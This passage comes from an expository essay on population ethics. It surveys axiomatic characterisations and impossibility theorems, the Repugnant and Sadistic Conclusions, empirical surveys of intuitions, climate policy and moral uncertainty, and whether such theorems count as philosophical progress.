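A weaker condition, utility independence, lets the ranking depend on how many unaffected people there are but not on how well off they are, so the critical level can vary with population size. Suppose the level is 0 for the fourth person to exist and 9 for the fifth. If Euclid is the only outsider, the second child is the fourth person, and having that child is better. If historians discover that Euclid had a twin, the second child becomes the fifth person, and helping the first child is better.

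Other characterisations derive the same family from different conditions. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, required independence only of the welfare of people who are dead. *Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (2022) shows that, given basic axioms, a critical-level view that maximises expected value is equivalent to holding that higher welfare should go to the possible people who are more likely to exist. Under this condition, if one possible person has a 90% chance of existing and another has a 10% chance, it is better that the first would have welfare of 80 and the second 20 than the reverse. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) derives a related family, which includes the total view, from another set of weak assumptions about risk.

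### Deriving the zero point

These theorems take welfare numbers as given, including the zero. Rusonik and Gilboa (2025), in *Population Ethics*, derive the numbers instead. They start with a set of positions that people can occupy, such as combinations of income and health, and describe a population by how many people are in each position. A social planner's ranking of these populations has to meet three conditions.

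- Weak order: the ranking is complete and transitive.
- Union: if one population is at least as good as another, this remains true when we add the same third population to both, and vice versa.
- Archimedeanity: if population K is better than population L, then enough copies of K added to any population make it better than any other population with the same number of copies of L.

The planner's ranking meets these conditions exactly when we can assign a number to each position so that populations rank by the sum of their members' numbers. In the proof, each population is a point in a space with one dimension per position. Union implies that only the difference between two populations matters, so the proof only needs to sort differences into improvements, losses and ties. A flat boundary through the origin separates the improvements from the losses, and the coefficients in its equation are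 the numbers for the positions.

The planner can choose the scale's unit but not its zero point. If one person in comfort is exactly as good as four people in modest circumstances, the numbers could be 4 and 1, or 8 and 2. Adding 10 to 4 and 1 wouldn't work, because 14 and 11 aren't in a ratio of four to one. A position has a positive number if adding someone there makes the world better and a negative number if it makes the world worse.

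This obtains a threshold without assuming one, but it doesn't decide between the total view and critical-level views. Rusonik and Gilboa interpret the zero as the position in which the planner thinks people are indifferent between existing and not existing, but the three conditions don't require that interpretation. A planner with a critical level of 5 also satisfies them, and will assign −2 to a life worth 3 to the person living it. The derived zero is then the planner's critical level, and the total view and critical-level views still disagree about whether that level coincides with a neutral life.

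Rusonik and Gilboa credit the philosopher Jacob Nebel with pointing out that a 1971 book on the foundations of measurement contains a more general version of the theorem. They don't present the theorem as an argument for utilitarianism, and they regard Archimedeanity as the condition that most limits where adding up is reasonable. Suppose the planner thinks one living person is better than one dead person, and one person with $1,100 a month is better than one with $1,000. Archimedeanity then implies that enough $100 raises outweigh a death. Lexical theorists reject Archimedeanity, and average theorists reject Union.

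Completeness is open to doubt too. Rusonik and Gilboa defend it because somebody will have to make the decisions anyway. *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social* (2024) instead allows gaps in the ranking of prospects, and characterises the views that use a set of critical levels, like the range from 0 to 5 described earlier. Adding a further condition, Negative Dominance, reduces the set to a single level. Under this condition, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one possible outcome of the other.

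A range breaks this condition, for example, when we compare two people at 10 for certain with an even chance of one person at 18 or three people at 8.

| Critical level | Two at 10 | One at 18 | Three at 8 | Expected value of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 | 9 | 11 |

Neither outcome of the gamble is better than the certain population, because neither scores higher at both ends of the range. But the gamble itself is better, because its expected value is higher by 1 at every level in the range. Anyone who wants to keep the range has to accept this.

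### One axiom more

In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen argued that positive and negative results of this kind are closely related, although the positive results above can seem far removed from Arrhenius's theorems. When several procedures meet a set of axioms, Sen explains, we have to add axioms until only one procedure remains. He calls this "something of an exercise in brinkmanship" because we are moving towards an impossibility and must stop just before we reach it. Once only one theory is left, adding any condition that it fails rules out every theory.

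The work of Blackorby and colleagues fits this description closely.

| Conditions | What is left |
|---|---|
| The four basic conditions and utility independence | Critical-level views whose level may vary with population size |
| The same, with existence independence instead | Critical-level views with one fixed level |
| Add: avoid the Repugnant Conclusion | Critical-level views with one fixed positive level |
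| Add: avoid the Sadistic Conclusion | Nothing |

The third row is a characterisation and the fourth is an impossibility theorem, and they differ by one condition. Blackorby and colleagues accept the conditions in the third row but not the one added in the fourth. They think independence matters more than avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion, partly because nobody can find out how many people lived in the distant past or how well they lived. They suspect that in practice decision-makers will have to act as if independence were true. A defender of the total view would accept the condition in the last row and reject the one in the third.

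Sen concludes that an impossibility result close to a theory doesn't show that the theory, or the subject, is fragile. Whenever axioms single out one rule, adding a condition that the rule violates produces an impossibility. The important question is whether the axioms are reasonable, and the impossibility is a problem only if we have good reason to accept the added condition.

### How social choice theory recovered from Arrow

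Sen drew on the history of social choice theory, which studies how to combine the interests or opinions of many people into one ranking. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three options and a finite group of at least two people, no method of combining individual rankings can meet all four of the following mild conditions. The method must give a complete and transitive ranking whatever the individuals' rankings are. It must rank one option above another if everybody does. Its ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. It must not let any one person dictate the result.

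Majority voting fails the first of these conditions. Consider three people whose welfare would be as follows under options A, B and C.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Cat | Total | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 8 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 7 | 24 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 1 |

If each person votes for the option that is best for them, A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C and C beats A, so voting produces a cycle. But voting uses only each person's ranking of the options and ignores how well off they would be in each. B has the highest total welfare, and its worst-off person is better off than the worst-off person in A or C.

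Arrow had excluded such comparisons because most economists of the 1940s thought that comparing different people's welfare had no scientific basis. So theorists first tried modifying his other conditions, and they kept running into new difficulties. In 1965 the economist William Baumol remarked that statements about the significance of welfare economics had begun to resemble obituary notices.

Allowing comparisons between people changed this. Sen reports that measuring how strongly each person prefers one option to another doesn't help if each person has a separate scale. But knowing who is better off than whom, even without knowing by how much, is enough for the rule that favours the worst-off, which ranks B first. If we can also compare the sizes of gains and losses, we can use totals. The comparisons needn't be exact. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than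 all the other Romans together lost, even without a common scale for everyone's welfare. Sen used this broader information in his work on measuring poverty and inequality.

Arrhenius's theorems already allow such comparisons, so population ethicists can't use the same remedy in the same form. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the lexical view's richer scale of welfare, which Thornley's theorem about small risks challenges. Sen's work is still a reason to check whether an impossibility theorem depends on an assumption about information before giving up one of its ethical conditions.

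### Agreement in large worlds

Theories that differ in principle can also agree about particular choices. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas prove this for several theories that violate separability. Additive theories, such as the total and critical-level views, calculate a population's value by adding up a separate contribution from each person. The average view isn't additive, but with enough unaffected people it agrees with a critical-level view whose level is those people's average welfare.

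The proof for the average view needs only a little algebra. Suppose the background population has average welfare c, and we add a group of people to it. The new average minus c equals the critical-level value of the added group divided by the total number of people. When the background is very large, that total is almost the same whichever group we add, so the group with the higher critical-level value gives the higher average.

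If nobody else exists, the average view prefers ten people at 100 to 25 people at 50. Now suppose there is also a background population whose average welfare is 10. With c at 10, the critical-level values are 900 for the first group and 1,000 for the second, which favours the second.

| Background at 10 | Average with 10 people at 100 | Average with 25 people at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
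| 100 | 18.18 | 18.00 |
| 125 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| 1,000 | 10.89 | 10.98 |

The two groups tie at 125 background people, and above that number the average view always agrees with the critical-level view. Tarsney and Thomas give a general formula for this threshold.

The result matters most for choices about very large future populations. In Tarsney and Thomas's example, ten billion people are at welfare level 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create many new people at 1.5. With no background population, the average view prefers the first option however many new people there would be. But if we could create 100 billion people, a background population of about 4.3 billion with neutral lives would be enough to make the average view prefer creating them. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population, which may include past animals and distant aliens, is orders of magnitude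 larger than the present and near-future human population. Average theorists may then have to care about human extinction in much the same way as total theorists do.

Much disagreement remains. The average view comes to agree with the total view only if the background average is zero. If most animals' lives have been bad, that average could be negative, and under the average view, adding people whose lives are slightly worse than nothing would count as an improvement. Variable-value views such as Ng's Theory X′ converge with the same critical-level view, but some need a far larger background. Theories that subtract a penalty for inequality converge with views that give extra weight to the worse-off, with weights that depend on how welfare is distributed in the background.

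The required background also grows with the populations we are comparing. If the choice is between 1,000 people at 100 and 2,500 at 50, the threshold rises from 125 to 12,500. So however large the background is, the average and critical-level views disagree about some possible choices. A version of the average view that counts only future people is harder to reconcile with the critical-level view, because it excludes past people from the background.

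One theory in their survey does not converge with any additive view that always counts a gain to someone as an improvement. It ranks people from the worst-off upwards and gives each person a fixed fraction of the previous person's weight. Suppose the fraction is nine tenths, and 100 background people are at level 100. The theory then prefers adding two people at 99 to adding one at 98 and one at 1,000, because the person at 1,000 is ranked last and gets almost no weight. Tarsney and Thomas regard some of the theory's implications as crazy. Besides bringing other theories together, the study of large backgrounds thus gives a reason to reject this one.

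### A rule that avoids both conclusions

In 2001, Blackorby and colleagues showed that a theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ever ranking a population of bad lives above a population of good ones. Their restricted critical-level view applies the critical-level formula when average welfare is above the critical level, the average view when average welfare is positive but no higher than that level, and the total view when it is zero or negative. It ranks any population in the first group above any in the second, and any in the second above any in the third.

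That is a weaker achievement than it may appear, because it concerns whole populations and not additions to them. For example, with 100 people at welfare level 100 and a critical level of 30, adding ten people at −10 gives an average of 90 and a value of 6,600. Adding 1,000 people at 10 instead gives an average of about 18 and a value of −0.4, so adding the ten bad lives still counts as better.

Sakamoto (2022), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, deals with additions too. The proposed ranking satisfies anonymity, strong Pareto, a version of continuity, and the principle that moving welfare from a better-off to a worse-off person doesn't make things worse. The value of a population is the sum of two terms:

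V = f(g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) + G

In the first term, g turns each person's welfare into a contribution, with zero for a neutral life, and can give extra weight to the worse-off. The function f always rises with the sum of these contributions but never exceeds a fixed limit. The second term, G, is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (the nth root of the product) if all lives are worth living, and zero if any life is neutral or worse.

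For illustration, let g leave welfare unchanged and let f(S) = 10 × S / (1,000 + |S|), so the ceiling is 10. Ten people at 100 have a value of 5 + 100 = 105. Any number of people at level 1 have a value below 10 + 1 = 11, so the Repugnant Conclusion is false under this formula. Adding ten people at −10 to the earlier population of 100 people at 100 gives a value of about 9, because G becomes zero, while adding 1,000 people at 10 gives about 22. The formula guarantees that adding the good lives is better in every such case.

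The drawback is that a single neutral life can remove most of a population's value. The 100 people at 100 have a value of about 109. Adding one person at exactly zero reduces G to zero, leaving about 9. No improvement in the lives of the original hundred can make up for this, since the first term can never reach 10. A world with a trillion people at level one million and one person at zero would therefore be worse than a world with just one person, at level 10. Sakamoto acknowledges that one neutral life could ruin a "galactic utopia" and calls such implications implausible.

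The ranking also violates Arrhenius's Dominance Addition. Raising the ten people at 100 to 101 and adding 990 people at level 1 lowers the value from 105 to about 8.

The rule has a further problem in the actual world, where somebody has presumably had a life that was neutral or worse. G is then zero whatever we do, and the first term alone decides the ranking. In this illustration, the rule is then equivalent to the total view, so adding 1,001 people at level 1 is better than adding ten at 100. A different g may change the number of drab lives needed, but some number is always enough. So although the rule avoids the Repugnant Conclusion for whole populations, it implies it for additions to any world that contains a life that is neutral or worse.

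Sakamoto proves that the problem extends beyond this formula. Suppose we require that some improvement in existing people's lives can make up for adding one neutral life. If adding good lives is never worse than adding bad ones, then adding one life just above zero is at least as good as adding a million just below it, and adding a million just above zero is at least as good as adding one just below it. As the welfare of these lives approaches zero, continuity implies that adding one neutral life and adding a million are equally good. The same improvement therefore makes up for a million neutral lives, or any larger number. Sharing the welfare equally among everybody then produces an enormous population with lives barely worth living that is better than the original, which is the Repugnant Conclusion.

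One can escape this proof by giving up continuity across populations. Sakamoto's example is a theory that ranks populations by how little negative welfare they contain and uses positive welfare only to break ties. But on that theory, adding one very slightly bad life makes things worse however much everyone else gains.

A stronger condition against sadism rules out more views. It requires that whenever one population is better than another, adding the first is at least as good as adding the second. Together with strong Pareto and continuity, this is equivalent to utility independence, the condition that Blackorby and colleagues used. If there is also a critical level for at least one population, and equalising welfare never makes things worse, then every population has the same critical level. Enough lives slightly above that level are also better than any other population, which is close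 to the Repugnant Conclusion if the level is low. If the level is high, say 60, one person at 60 is better than a billion people at 59.

Sakamoto therefore describes the escape from the two conclusions as superficial. He thinks the acceptable theories either keep independence and accept a conclusion of this kind, or give up independence to avoid it. He doubts that any axiomatic analysis can settle how much existing people should lose for the sake of additional people, and suggests studying the question with economic and philosophical experiments.

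## Have the theorems brought agreement or helped with decisions?

No proof has led population ethicists to settle on one theory, but some of them have agreed on something more modest. In 2021 the journal *Utilitas* published a short statement by 29 authors, most of them philosophers and economists. Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, wrote that avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal, and endorsed three claims:

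1. A theory can imply the Repugnant Conclusion and still be adequate.
2. The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent.
3. Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

The statement takes no position on the total view, on any population policy, or on whether the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Someone could sign it and still think that avoiding the conclusion counts heavily in a theory's favour, provided they didn't think that failing to avoid it disqualifies a theory.

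Anyone who accepts the first claim can drop the condition against the Repugnant Conclusion from the earlier impossibility theorems, and the total view meets all the remaining conditions. But Arrhenius's fifth and sixth theorems instead use a condition against the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which the statement doesn't mention.

The signatories accept these claims for different reasons, and some reject arguments that others rely on. One argument is that our intuitions about the case are unreliable. We can't picture very large numbers, we are bad at adding up many tiny amounts, and we may imagine ourselves among the people and so favour the population with the better lives. We may also mistake a life "barely worth living" for a bad one. Another argument is that the impossibility theorems are strong evidence that the Repugnant Conclusion is true.

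Other signatories think that the Repugnant Conclusion is harmless in practice, because no real population could grow large enough. Others think that it is ill-defined, because we have no concept of a life worth living that doesn't already depend on a ranking of populations. A person-affecting theorist may also see no reason to prefer the smaller population if the two contain different people and a drab life is the best that anyone in the larger one could have had. These arguments are hard to combine. For example, someone who thinks that the conclusion is ill-defined can hardly also think that the theorems show it to be true.

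### Does every theory have a repugnant conclusion?

Spears and Budolfson (2021), in *Repugnant conclusions*, give a further reason not to use the repugnant conclusion as a test. Economists and philosophers usually define it as a comparison between two whole populations with nobody in common. Real choices always leave some people unaffected, if only those who have already died. Spears and Budolfson therefore also count choices between adding excellent lives and adding drab ones to a population that exists either way.

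The average view implies the conclusion in some of these cases, as Francis's proof also showed, and the total view doesn't always give the same verdict. In Spears and Budolfson's example, ten people at −10 exist whatever we do.

| Added to ten people at −10 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 people at 9 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 10,000 people at 0.000001 | −99.99 | −0.01 |

The total view favours adding the ten people with good lives, but the average view favours adding the crowd with almost neutral lives, because the crowd dilutes the suffering more.

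Their theorem extends this to a large class of theories, and to the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Its main premise, Aggregation, limits how much a small group can matter. If enough people in a population are at some welfare level, the population is worse than one of the same size with everyone slightly above that level, and better than one with everyone slightly below it, no matter what happens to a few others. The theorem also needs a modest assumption about good lives. In one version, if two populations each have perfect equality and positive welfare, and one is both larger and better off, that one is better.

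The following example uses the average view, with a background population of 1,990 people at level 1. Each row is better than the one above.

| Population | Average | Premise used |
|---|---|---|
| Background, plus 10 at 100 | 1.495 | |
| 2,000 at 1.5 | 1.5 | Aggregation |
| 12,000 at 2.5 | 2.5 | Larger and better off |
| Background, plus 10 at −100 and 10,000 at 3 | 2.58 | Aggregation |

So adding ten terrible lives and many drab ones is better than adding ten excellent lives. The same three steps work for other theories that meet the premises, though the numbers may differ. These theories include the total view, the average view, variable-value views and versions of each that give extra weight to the worse-off.

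Critical-level views and maximin avoid the theorem because they violate its premises. To include them, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again, allowing tiny benefits to go to existing people as well as new ones. Suppose we can raise somebody from −200 to −199.9. Maximin ranks outcomes only by how the worst-off person fares, so it ranks doing this and adding ten people at −100 above leaving the person at −200 and adding ten people at 100. On a critical-level view with c at 5, raising a million existing people by 0.01 each adds 10,000, which outweighs the 2,000 lost by adding ten people at −100 instead of ten at 100.

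They argue from these results that repugnance can't help us choose a theory. If implying the usual version of the conclusion disqualifies a theory, then implying the version with unaffected people should too, since whatever seems repugnant is present in both. But that would disqualify every theory they consider plausible, and they don't believe every theory is unacceptable. They infer that implying either version doesn't disqualify a theory.

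This argument doesn't cover the lexical view, because Spears and Budolfson represent welfare by ordinary numbers. In the love-and-money model, neither drab lives nor tiny gains in money can make up for the love that ten excellent lives add, no matter who else exists. A lexical theorist can therefore still require a theory to avoid repugnance, though the lexical view keeps the drawbacks already described.

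Arrhenius had considered a condition much like the one against repugnant additions, but he concluded that it was too strong to be an adequacy condition because it ruled out too many theories at once (reported in Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears 2020, *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*). He kept weaker conditions against repugnance, and some of these still distinguish between theories.

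With the background of 1,990 people, adding ten excellent lives is worse than adding the crowd on the average view. But adding 1,000 excellent lives raises the average to about 34, which no number of people at level 3 can match. On the total view, a large enough crowd outweighs any number of excellent lives. The average view therefore satisfies Weak Quality Addition, a condition in Arrhenius's sixth theorem, and the total view doesn't. Nearly every familiar theory has repugnant instances, as Spears and Budolfson say, but it doesn't follow that the theories are all equally repugnant.

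Some people draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which gives priority to preventing suffering, still uses the Very Repugnant Conclusion as an objection to views on which happiness can offset suffering. It adds that on many such views the drab lives could all be roller-coaster lives that include unbearable suffering. Someone who finds this intolerable may regard a proof that many theories share the problem as a reason to reject them all. Spears and Budolfson's argument won't persuade that person, because it has as a premise that at least one of the theories is acceptable.

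### What do other people think?

Philosophers often defend the conditions in these theorems as intuitive, usually based on their own and their colleagues' reactions. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) studied a wider group in *Population ethical intuitions*, running nine experiments with a total of 5,776 Americans recruited online.

Three of the experiments concerned the balance of happiness and suffering. Participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, some extremely happy and the rest extremely unhappy, and said what share would have to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. The average answer was about 76%. This could mean that they thought suffering mattered more, or just that they pictured torture as more intense than falling in love, the two examples in the question. A later experiment, with 278 participants, used mild experiences and told participants that the happiness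 and suffering were equally intense. The average was 62%, and the most common answer was 51%.

In two experiments, participants judged whether adding one person would make a world better or worse. In the first, 157 participants used a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning equally good. Their average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person to a million neutral people and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy person, so they judged the benefit and the harm to be about equally large. The second experiment, with 369 participants, found the same symmetry in an empty world and in one with ten billion people. These answers conflict with Narveson's view that we should be neutral about making happy people, and with the view that only the creation of unhappy people matters. Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier survey by Spears in which only 15% of respondents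 took that second view about a couple deciding whether to have a child.

The remaining experiments compared total happiness with average happiness. When two populations had the same total, participants strongly favoured the one with the higher average, for example 4,000 people at 60 over 6,000 at 40. Another experiment, with 461 participants, compared 1,000 people at level 100 with larger, less happy populations. Some participants were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think hard. In the results below, 1 means the smaller population is definitely better and 7 means the larger one is.

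| Larger population | Gut reaction | Reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

Participants accepted a drop in welfare from 100 to 90 in exchange for a population a hundred times larger, but not a drop to 50. Multiplying the larger population by another 10,000 hardly changed the result. This looks like the pattern behind Arrhenius's first theorem, in which people accept a small step down but reject where repeated steps lead. The responses don't contradict each other, though. Three steps of the kind participants accepted lead from 1,000 people at 100 to a billion at about 73, and the experiment didn't test a billion people at that level.

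These participants seem to support some of the theorems' intuitive conditions more strongly than others. They seem to dislike trading quality for quantity even more than Parfit did, since a life at 50 on this scale is far better than one barely worth living. Their support for the idea that extra good lives do no harm is weaker. The happy person they welcomed was far above the existing population's average, so the average view would welcome that person too. In another experiment, participants slightly preferred a civilisation of one billion happy people to one of ten billion equally happy people. That preference is hard to reconcile with the idea that extra lives do no harm, although some participants mentioned overcrowding despite instructions to ignore it.

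More surprisingly for philosophers, participants judged it better to add suffering people to an already miserable world if doing so raised average welfare. Most philosophers treat this implication of the average view as a decisive objection to it. Participants' preference for the population with the better total welfare grew stronger when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect.

The experiments didn't test the weakest conditions, such as Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, which the later theorems depend on most. Caviola and colleagues describe the closest evidence, a pilot study by other researchers. Its 14 participants considered a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and other people a minute of equally intense pleasure each. All but one said that no number of beneficiaries would make them press it. The sample is tiny, and people can refuse to hurt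 someone without judging the outcome worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports a less extreme result on a similar question. On average, people wanted about 100 happy lives for every unhappy one before they would push a button to create a new world.

The answers also depend on how well people understand the questions. When the two populations had equal totals, only 47% of participants recognised this, although the results were similar among those who got the arithmetic right. Reinstein, summarising two evaluations commissioned by The Unjournal, called the study a strong start that needs follow-up before anyone can be confident about what people in general think. So far, the study gives little support to the claim that ordinary people share the theorems' premises, but it can't refute it either.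 Average ratings also don't show what each person believes, and only an individual's own beliefs can be inconsistent in the way the theorems describe.

### Must climate policy wait?

Governments are making decisions that affect future populations while these questions are still open. Broome thinks this is a serious problem for climate policy. A catastrophe might be unlikely, but it could kill billions of people or prevent them from existing, so the loss of population could be a large part of the expected harm from climate change. He argues that we can't work out what we should do if we don't know how to value that loss, yet "climate change will not wait while we sort ourselves out". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also said that the choice between total and average well-being will greatly affect our conclusions.

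Arrhenius and colleagues offer two reasons to worry less. One is that different theories may recommend the same policy. Suppose that both total and average welfare keep rising as a country cuts its carbon emissions to zero. On the total view, a 90% cut might be much worse than a full one, and on the average view only slightly worse, but both views recommend the full cut.

Their more realistic example is a programme that improves the education and status of women and girls in developing countries. Suppose the women who benefit have better lives and choose to have fewer children. On the total view, the loss of some good lives this century counts against the programme. But if a smaller population slows climate change and so makes humanity more likely to survive, the expected number of future good lives may rise by more than enough to outweigh this loss. Average welfare also rises, because people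 in every period are better off and more of them live in later, richer times. The total and average views then both favour the programme, and so does maximin if the worst-off also gain.

The example assumes effects that Arrhenius and colleagues admit social scientists couldn't establish with certainty. They believe that every plausible theory would support the programme, but someone with Knutsson's views might not, since a longer future could contain more bad lives as well as more good ones. Theories can also agree on the best policy and disagree about the alternatives. A politician who has to trade climate policy against health care needs to know how much worse a 95% cut is than a full one, and the theories may disagree about that. They may diverge further if we count wild animals, because a changing environment may affect the number of animals more than their wellbeing.

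The other reason for optimism is that real populations have a maximum size. The theorems assume that we can always add more people. A policy-maker could instead set a limit as high as 10⁵⁸, one estimate of how many simulated human lives the available energy in the universe could support. Arrhenius and colleagues describe theories that agree with the total view up to such a limit and let the value of extra people level off beyond it. They avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because, past the limit, drab lives can't keep adding value. Within the limit, they also satisfy versions of the other conditions from an early impossibility theorem.

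Arrhenius and colleagues themselves raise a problem with this solution. If an excellent life is worth 100 drab ones and the limit is 10⁵⁸ people, the total view still ranks some drab population above any excellent population smaller than 10⁵⁶, including the ten billion excellent lives in Parfit's original example. If people object to trading quality for quantity, rather than to the lack of a limit, the bounded theories haven't avoided what they find repugnant. New impossibility theorems might then apply within the limit, though nobody had proved one when Arrhenius and colleagues wrote.

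Their argument shows that uncertainty about the right theory need not prevent a decision, but showing that the theories agree about any particular climate policy would take detailed modelling. The average view and critical-level views converge in large populations, which may help in some cases, but the critical level itself remains in dispute.

### Acting without knowing the right theory

When theories disagree and a decision can't wait, we need a way to take several of them into account. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) examines the proposal that we treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We would give each theory a probability, use those probabilities to weight the values the theories assign to each option, and choose the option with the highest expected moral value.

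In their example, population A has 4 people at welfare level 50 and population B has 16 people at level 25. On the average view, A is better by 25 units, and on the total view, B is better by 200. Someone who gives each view a probability of one half gets an expected difference of (½ × −25) + (½ × 200) = 87.5 in favour of B.

This result assumes that a unit on one theory's scale is worth the same as a unit on the other's. The average view doesn't require that. Multiplying all of its values by a million leaves its ranking of populations unchanged but puts A far ahead in the calculation. Several philosophers, including Broome, have claimed there is no fact about how the scales compare, and if they are right, the method can't be applied. Greaves and Ord survey ways to set the scales. One is to match theories where they agree, for example on the value of improving the life of someone who already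 exists. Another is to stipulate that each theory has the same amount at stake between its best and worst options.

They then prove a result that holds for almost any choice of scale. Suppose someone gives the total view a probability of only 1% and the average view 99%, and is considering whether to add one person at level 10 to n people at level 100. The total rises by 10 however many people there are, while the average falls by 90 / (n + 1). The expected moral value of adding the person is therefore

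0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 90 / (n + 1).

| Existing population | Expected moral value of adding the person |
|---|---|
| 100 | −0.78 |
| 1,000 | +0.01 |
| 1 million | +0.10 |

Once the population reaches about 900, the total view determines the choice despite its 1% probability. Making the average view count a million times more would only raise the threshold to about 900 million. The same happens with variable-value views and with person-affecting views that count only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. This is because the addition makes almost no difference on any of these theories when the population is large enough.

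Greaves and Ord find the same pattern in choices about human extinction and space settlement, where the more future people there could be, the more is at stake on the total view. If critical-level views also get some probability, one of them may dominate instead. Their rough calculations suggest that real populations may well be large enough for this. But their analysis leaves out theories with cyclic or incomplete rankings, which are among the main responses to the impossibility theorems.

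The main objection is that the method gives too much influence to a theory one thinks is almost certainly false. Someone who is 99% sure that the total view is wrong may act as if it were right whenever the numbers are large. The method also leads to versions of the Repugnant Conclusion. Greaves and Ord acknowledge that readers who dislike both the method and the total view may take this as a reason to reject the method, and say they have some sympathy with this reaction.

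The alternatives have problems too. We could act on whichever theory we find most probable, but if its probability is only 10%, we may choose an option that we are 90% sure is much worse. We could also rescale the theories for each choice so that they all have the same amount at stake. In the example above, the average view would then win at any population size. But each theory's weight would depend on which options were available, so adding an option that nobody wanted could change the decision.

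### How far has opinion moved?

The *Utilitas* statement is the clearest sign of agreement in the field, but its signatories chose to sign it, so it isn't a survey. Its corresponding author, Spears, had argued for the same position elsewhere. Arrhenius, who proved the best-known theorems, did not sign. Ng had accepted the Repugnant Conclusion in 1989, Torbjörn Tännsjö in 2002 and Broome in 2004, so for these three signatories the statement records an old opinion.

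Other signatories may have shifted more. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber published *Escaping the repugnant conclusion* in 2014, and seven years later both signed a statement that a theory does not have to escape it. They may not have changed their minds, since they had also defended their approach on other grounds. Susumu Cato signed too. *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021), which he wrote with Bossert and Kamaga, still lists avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion among the field's "well-established desiderata". The two positions are compatible, because a desirable feature need not be a requirement. In 2025, economists were still publishing new theories designed to avoid the conclusion.

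Parfit partly changed his mind. In a paper published in 2017, he called it a mistake to have rejected a principle merely because it led to the Repugnant Conclusion. Zuber and colleagues cite this remark with approval but grant that he might never have agreed with their three claims. Spears and Budolfson note that he was still trying to avoid the conclusion in the same paper.

The theorems probably contributed to the change. Some signatories treat them as arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion, and Spears and Budolfson base their case for dropping the requirement on a theorem. But Mackie and Hare accepted the conclusion in the 1980s, before Arrhenius proved his results, and most of the other arguments in the statement concern intuitions, practice or the meaning of a life worth living. The theorems seem to have led some philosophers and economists to treat the Repugnant Conclusion as one drawback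 among others, but not to conclude that any particular theory is worth accepting despite its drawbacks.

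## Is it progress to show that options are closed?

The theorems have not produced agreement on a theory, so whether they count as progress depends on what philosophers can hope to achieve. One influential answer is that philosophers can at least find out the drawbacks of each theory.

### The price of a theory

This answer comes from the philosopher David Lewis, in a 1983 passage that Beebee (2018) quotes at length in *Philosophical Scepticism and the Aims of Philosophy*. Lewis had co-written a dialogue in which two characters, Argle and Bargle, argue about whether holes are material objects. Argle thinks they are. His theory is simple, but it has odd implications for a cardboard tube with a small hole in its side. By the end, the two agree on the theory's advantages and on where it offends common sense. Bargle thinks it offends common sense too much, and Argle is willing to accept that,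 so, as Argle remarks, they are "only haggling". Lewis thought that a philosophical theory almost always "survives its refutation—at a price". Philosophers may be able to settle what a theory's drawbacks are and still disagree about whether to accept them.

Unlike a counterexample to a single theory, an impossibility theorem shows that every theory, including those nobody has thought of, must conflict with at least one of a set of intuitions. As Greaves puts it, choosing an axiology appears to mean choosing "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up".

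The remark fits people who share all the intuitions. It doesn't fit Knutsson, who gives up nothing he believed, and it only partly fits lexical theorists, who deny an assumption about the structure of welfare as well as an ethical condition. How much a person must give up also depends on how they avoid the contradiction. Greaves notes that every theorem known in 2017 assumed that the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, is false. Accepting that whole family of conclusions is therefore a single concession that avoids all of those theorems. People who respond in another way may have to make further concessions later, as lexical theorists did when Thornley introduced small risks.

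Beebee uses Lewis's picture to propose an aim for philosophy. She compares philosophers to detectives pooling what they know. If one officer has good evidence that the suspect lives with her mother, and another has equally good evidence that she lives with her sister, the team doesn't know where she lives. Philosophers are usually in this position, and they have no agreed way to weigh a theory's simplicity against its conflicts with common sense. So Beebee suggests that they stop aiming at knowledge and instead try to find out which sets of opinions remain stable under examination.

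By that standard an impossibility theorem is clearly progress, because it identifies a set of opinions that cannot be stable. But the standard is rather easy to meet. A total theorist and a critical-level theorist could each hold a stable set of opinions and still recommend opposite policies to a government that asked which future was better.

### Negative progress and convergence

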